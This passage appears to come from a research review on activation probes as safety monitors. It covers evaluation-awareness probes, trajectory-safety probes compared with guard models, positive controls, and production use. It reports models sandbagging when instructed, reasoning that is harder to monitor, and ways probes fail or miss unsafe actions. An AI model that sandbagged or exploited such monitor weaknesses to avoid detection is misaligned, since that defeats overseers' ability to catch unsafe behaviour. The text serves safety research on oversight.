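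The probe's mistakes also suggest that it responds partly to format. It classified some ordinary user requests as tests, including one to find the three least common values in a list, which resembles a maths benchmark question. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the prompt as a likely test. Steering along the probe's direction also did little to stop the model from sandbagging when told to. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence to the prompt to tell the model it was in real use recovered 83%.

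### Long agent trajectories

An agent's trajectory is the full record of an interaction, including the user's request, the agent's actions and the results its tools return. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, trained probes to classify whole trajectories as safe or unsafe, using six benchmarks. They compared them with guard models such as Llama Guard. The best of these was AgentDoG, which was built for agents. Macro-F1, the measure below, is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories:

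| Detector | All six benchmarks in the probe's training data | Tested benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Readout from several layers, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| AgentDoG | 62.3 | 61.1 |

AgentDoG received no further training in either case, so its scores differ only because the two columns use different trajectories from the benchmarks. The Qwen probe's lead over AgentDoG shrank from 18 points to 1.5 when the probe was tested on a benchmark it had not been trained on, and the Llama probe scored below AgentDoG.

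Probes transferred much worse to some benchmarks than to others. The Qwen probe fell from 95.0 to 85.4 on R-Judge, but from 77.5 to 41.7 on TraceSafe, a benchmark of faulty tool calls. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe trajectories, a detector that always gave the same verdict would score 33. Each benchmark defines "unsafe" differently, so part of the drop may come from inconsistent labels rather than from the probe.

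Jiao and Anderson also found that different kinds of harm lie along different directions in guard models' activations. They compared pairs of trajectories with identical messages and final actions, but one version lacked part of the description of the tool the agent called. The guard models' own outputs ranked the unsafe version higher no more often than chance, while a direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When the same information was missing from a tool the agent never called, the direction did little better than chance, so it wasn't just detecting a shorter description.

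This signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker towards the output, as expected of a suppressed signal, though the study doesn't identify a component that lowers it. Its direction was nearly at right angles to the one for openly harmful content, and each direction was worse at ranking pairs of the other kind. A probe trained on harmful requests can therefore miss an unsafe action when none of the messages is harmful.

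### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that detects no signal may be right, or it may be unable to detect the signal in that setting. A positive control helps to tell which. The researcher plants a signal and checks whether the probe finds it.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) used positive controls in a study of whether models can report changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered activations in layer 16 and asked the model whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs in two models, the answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, about the same as guessing. This could be because the changes left no trace to report, or because the scoring missed correct reports.

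To check whether the change left a trace in the activations, Ferrara ran 96 questions with and without it. A linear probe trained on 144 of the 192 resulting activations classified the other 48 with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. To check the scoring, Ferrara trained a copy of the Qwen model to report such changes. The copy correctly identified all 100 altered runs, whose changes it had not seen in training, and all 100 unaltered ones. Because the change left a trace and the test could register a report of it, the original models' failure to report it is informative.

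With only 48 test examples, the 75.0% could still have been luck. The accuracy of pure guessing would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 48) ≈ 0.072

or about 7 percentage points. Ferrara also measured the chance level directly by shuffling the labels, refitting the probe and testing it again, 200 times for each model. About one shuffled probe in 20 reached 62.5% or more, but none reached the accuracy of the real probe. A result of 60% on this test set would have meant nothing, even though it is above 50%.

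A positive control only shows that a method can find signals like the planted one. An altered activation may be much easier to detect than a weak tendency to refuse, so the planted signal should be about as strong as the one the researcher is looking for.

How the signal is planted also matters. Suppose a frozen refusal probe gives a low score at the end of a model's thinking. Adding the probe's own direction to the activations there would not test the probe, because doing so always raises the score. With the toy weights (2, −1), adding half the direction raises it by 0.5 × (2² + (−1)²) = 2.5, whatever the activations were. A better test is to apply the probe at the same position in runs known to end in refusal. If it also scores those low, its low score in the other runs is not evidence that a refusal signal was lost.

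### Probes in production

Developers have more reason to read activations as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

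Linear probes are fast. Jiao and Anderson's readouts took 40 milliseconds per trajectory, while a guard model of the same size took 215. The main difficulty is false alarms. David and Fomin cite a study by McKenzie and colleagues in which probes caught 43% of cases in unfamiliar data while raising false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. The best language-model monitor caught about 55%. If 1,000 of a million requests were harmful, a probe with these rates would catch 430 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

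A probe can still be useful as a first check. Oldfield and colleagues cite two studies that saved a lot of computation by running a probe on every input and passing only uncertain cases to a language model. Further training can change a model's activations in ways that make a probe miss its target, so developers need to retest the probe whenever they update the model.
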